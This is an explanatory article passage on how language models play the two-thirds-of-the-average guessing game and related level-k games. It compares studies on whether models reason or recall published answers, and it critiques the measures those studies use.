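Researchers have also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the guessing game. An experimenter can ask a model the same question a hundred times, then change a single phrase and ask again. But a model's answers are harder to interpret than a person's, because the vast amount of text used to train it very probably includes decades of writing about this game. A model that answers 0 may have worked through the steps, or it may be repeating the published answer.

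Repeating the equilibrium answer is a poor way to play against people, as the newspaper contests showed. A guess near 22 doesn't prove that a model has reasoned either, because the model could have learned from the same literature how many steps of reasoning ordinary players take.

### Early models and the first reasoning models

*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu 2025, first circulated in 2024) placed several types of model agents between level 0 and level 1, below the people in earlier experiments. Over repeated rounds, the agents' choices moved towards equilibrium much as people's do. The early versions of ChatGPT and Claude that Barak and Costa-Gomes used as opponents picked 50.

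Later models gave different results. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee 2025, first appeared in December 2024) compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each model answered 100 times in each version of the guessing game, normally as one of 11 players. The table gives the estimates of tau. Its last two columns cover Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 two-person games and the 11-20 game.

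| Player | p = 2/3 | p = 1/2 | p = 4/3 | p = 2/3, two players | 16 two-person games | 11-20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | excluded | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | excluded | 0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0 |
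| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| People | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Kader and Lee estimate a tau of 0 for Nagel's students when p is two thirds, while Camerer and colleagues estimate 1.1 for the same students. Part of the gap between people and models in the first column may therefore come from the estimation method.

Every model's tau fell when p changed from two thirds, the usual textbook value, to one half, and GPT-4's fell from 2.4 to 0.6. The estimates for people show no such fall. Both games require the same reasoning, and halving a number is, if anything, easier than taking two thirds of it. Some of the models' success with p at two thirds therefore probably came from familiarity with that version rather than from calculation.

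When p was four thirds, five of the six models had a tau of 0. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly learned from versions of the game in which the numbers go down. The result is weaker evidence of recall, because people also did badly in Camerer and colleagues' games with p above 1.

The 16 two-person games are a better test of calculation because the multipliers and limits change from game to game, so a model can't rely on one remembered answer. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash almost always failed a preliminary test of finding best responses, and Kader and Lee left them out. The three reasoning models did about as well as people or better. In the 11-20 game, however, people reasoned further than five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, has a low tau, but when Kader and Lee instead estimated the share of its answers at each level, it reasoned about as far as people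 or further. They say the two estimates differ because its answers were mostly at low levels with a separate cluster at a high one, a pattern that the hierarchy model fits badly.

Kader and Lee also had groups of 11 copies of the same model play ten rounds, with the average and the target announced after each round. All the groups moved towards equilibrium, which meant upwards when p was four thirds, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to get near it. As with Nagel's students, this movement does not necessarily mean that the models reasoned more deeply.

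### Weak and strong opponents

Another way to detect recall is to change the description of the opponents but keep the rules the same. A model that only repeats the published equilibrium will answer 0 whoever it faces. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models the game with p = 2/3 and told them they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Each model answered 50 times per condition. The prompt named the game and asked for the reasoning before the number. The table shows the median guesses of seven of the models.

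| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models like itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-4.1 nano had a median of 0 against humans. Kim classified 21 of the 28 models as clearly adjusting to their opponents, and 12 of these guessed between 12.5 and 22 against humans and 0 against AI models. These models were not always reciting 0, but they could still have been recalling two published facts, that fully rational players choose 0 and that ordinary people don't.

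This adjustment requires only a view of how well different opponents reason, though Kim treats it as a sign of self-awareness. The students in Agranov and colleagues' experiment also chose lower numbers against opponents with more training.

If all 28 models in the study had played one another with their median guesses against AI models, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5. The 13 models that chose 0 would have lost because, like many of the newspaper readers, they overestimated how far the other players would reason.

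In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments, and described the original players to them as their opponents. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their guesses moved in the expected direction when the game changed, and were lower than people's had been. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts the models' guesses at around 18, compared with 37 for people. None of the five models recognised that guessing 0 can't lose in the two-player version.

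HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as often losing because they play "too smart". Whether they do depends on the other players. Against Nagel's students, a guess of 18 would have been 6.5 below the target of 24.5, and about a quarter of the students picked closer numbers, near 22. In the newspaper contests, where the winning numbers were between 13 and 17, 18 would have been slightly too high.

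*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores models on how often they win against the recorded guesses of people who played on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. Guessing close to equilibrium therefore helps a model only if the people it faces also guess close to it.

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis reworded the two-player game to make it harder for models to rely on published analyses (*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, 2025). They compared the models' play with that of Grosskopf and Nagel's 132 students and 130 professionals. They also had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o play as first-year students and as professors of game theory. Rewording the game makes a stricter test than naming it in the prompt, but a model may still recognise the rules.

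### A fixed level for each type of game

Teo argues that a language model retrieves a level that its training has linked to the type of game and keeps to it, rather than working out a level for the particular game. Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Using a single family keeps differences between developers out of the comparison.

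In the guessing game, the prompt described 18 players and a target of 0.6667 times the average, and asked for only a number in reply, which left a model less room to write out its steps than Kim's prompt did. Thirty copies of the model answered under each combination of settings. At three of the five randomness settings, guesses fell steadily as model size increased, if the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter models are excluded. The guesses of Nagel's students averaged 36.7 and were spread over many numbers, while each model's guesses were concentrated on one or two.

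The two exceptions show that a level inferred from a single number can be unreliable. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.9, almost the equilibrium guess, when Teo stored it in a heavily compressed form. It averaged 44.5 in a less compressed form and 39.2 with little or no compression, both between levels 0 and 1.

The 32-billion-parameter model chose 44.44 at every randomness setting. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the highest guess left after two rounds of deleting dominated guesses, and it does not match any level in the chain that starts from 50. The model may have applied the multiplier twice but started from 100 instead of 50, or repeated a number from a textbook account of deletion.

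Most of Teo's evidence for fixed levels comes from a different game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a common pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every player for each token put in. Among 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

The 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds. When the prompt announced the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Teo concludes that it responded to the kind of game but not to which round it was in.

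The observation is useful, but the public goods game is a poor measure of levels. A player has 1 for each token she keeps and gets back 0.4 for each one she contributes, so anyone who cares only about her own tokens contributes nothing at every level from 1 upward. Contributions above 0 reflect something else, such as a wish to cooperate. Teo's models also played the guessing game only once, so their guesses can't show whether a level stays fixed over several rounds. In Kader and Lee's repeated guessing game, other models changed their choices.

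### Games in which every level chooses differently

Zhang and Sarkar's *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) addresses both recall and choices that fit several levels. It cites two other 2026 studies as evidence of recall. Nie and colleagues found that models did much worse in games with random payoffs than in well-known games, and Georgousis and colleagues found that models kept playing the familiar strategy after changed payoffs moved the equilibrium.

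Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which different levels make different choices, up to level 9 or 10. One is a variant of the 11-20 game in which players request between 50 and 70 and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the opponent, or 8 for asking for one less. If level 0 asks for 70, the next levels ask for 68, 66 and so on, down to 50 at level 10.

In this game, a model could find the first step and keep subtracting two. To detect this shortcut, Zhang and Sarkar put five players in a ring. Each chooses a number from 1 to 20 and receives it, plus 10 if it is exactly three less than the left neighbour's number and 3 if it is exactly seven more than the right neighbour's. From level 0 to level 9, the choices are

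20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

The fourth step goes up from 11 to 18, because choosing 18 pays 21 while choosing 8 would pay only 18. A model that kept subtracting three would be wrong from level 4 on.

The prompts told the models to play as rational game theorists and think step by step. In one condition, the prompts also described the opponent. For levels 0 to 3 they used a phrase such as "a basic strategic thinker", and for levels 4 to 9 they named the level and defined it. In the other condition, the models could look up 30 past choices by the opponent. The table shows the percentage of the time each model made the choice one level above its opponent's, averaged over levels 1 to 10 (1 to 9 in the ring).

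| Model | 11-20 game: told / shown | Ring: told / shown | Auction: told / shown | Bargaining: told / shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 41 / 61 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 86 / 64 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 71 / 66 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 87 / 55 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models were right between 71 and 93 percent of the time. Continuing a simple pattern can't explain their results in the ring, and memory can't easily explain them either, since the game was new.

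Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearly always within one level of the right answer, but from level 5 on it tended to play one level too low. The best responses in its written reasoning were correct, but there was one too few of them. The new wording may have caused the error, because the description of opponents changed from words to numbered levels at level 5. A player would make the same mistake by treating "Level 5" as the level to play instead of the level to best respond to.

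Zhang and Sarkar tested no human subjects, but they note that earlier ring games for people were designed for at most about four levels. People in those experiments had to decide for themselves how far to reason, whereas Zhang and Sarkar's prompts specified the opponent's depth. The models are more comparable to the students whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained to play against a computer with a known rule, most of whom could also find the best guess. The test shows that the models could calculate up to ten steps on request, but not how many they would take against an unknown opponent.

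The models did far worse in the auction and the bargaining game when they saw only past choices, but the scoring probably explains much of this. The past choices included random errors, with errors that lost more payoff being rarer, and the answer scored as correct was the best response to the opponent's most common choice. In the auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. Under Zhang and Sarkar's error formula, a level-4 opponent bids 4 about 63 percent of the time and more than 4 nearly all the rest of the time. A bid of 5, the answer scored as correct, then earns 4.0 on average, while a bid of 6 earns 4.9.

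The difference is larger in the bargaining game. Two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. Less than half the time, a level-4 opponent demands 16, and otherwise it usually demands less. The measure counts 15 as the correct demand, but 15 earns about 5.6 on average, while 12 earns about 8.9. A model that responded well to everything it had seen would score close to 0 on this measure, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models misjudged their opponents.
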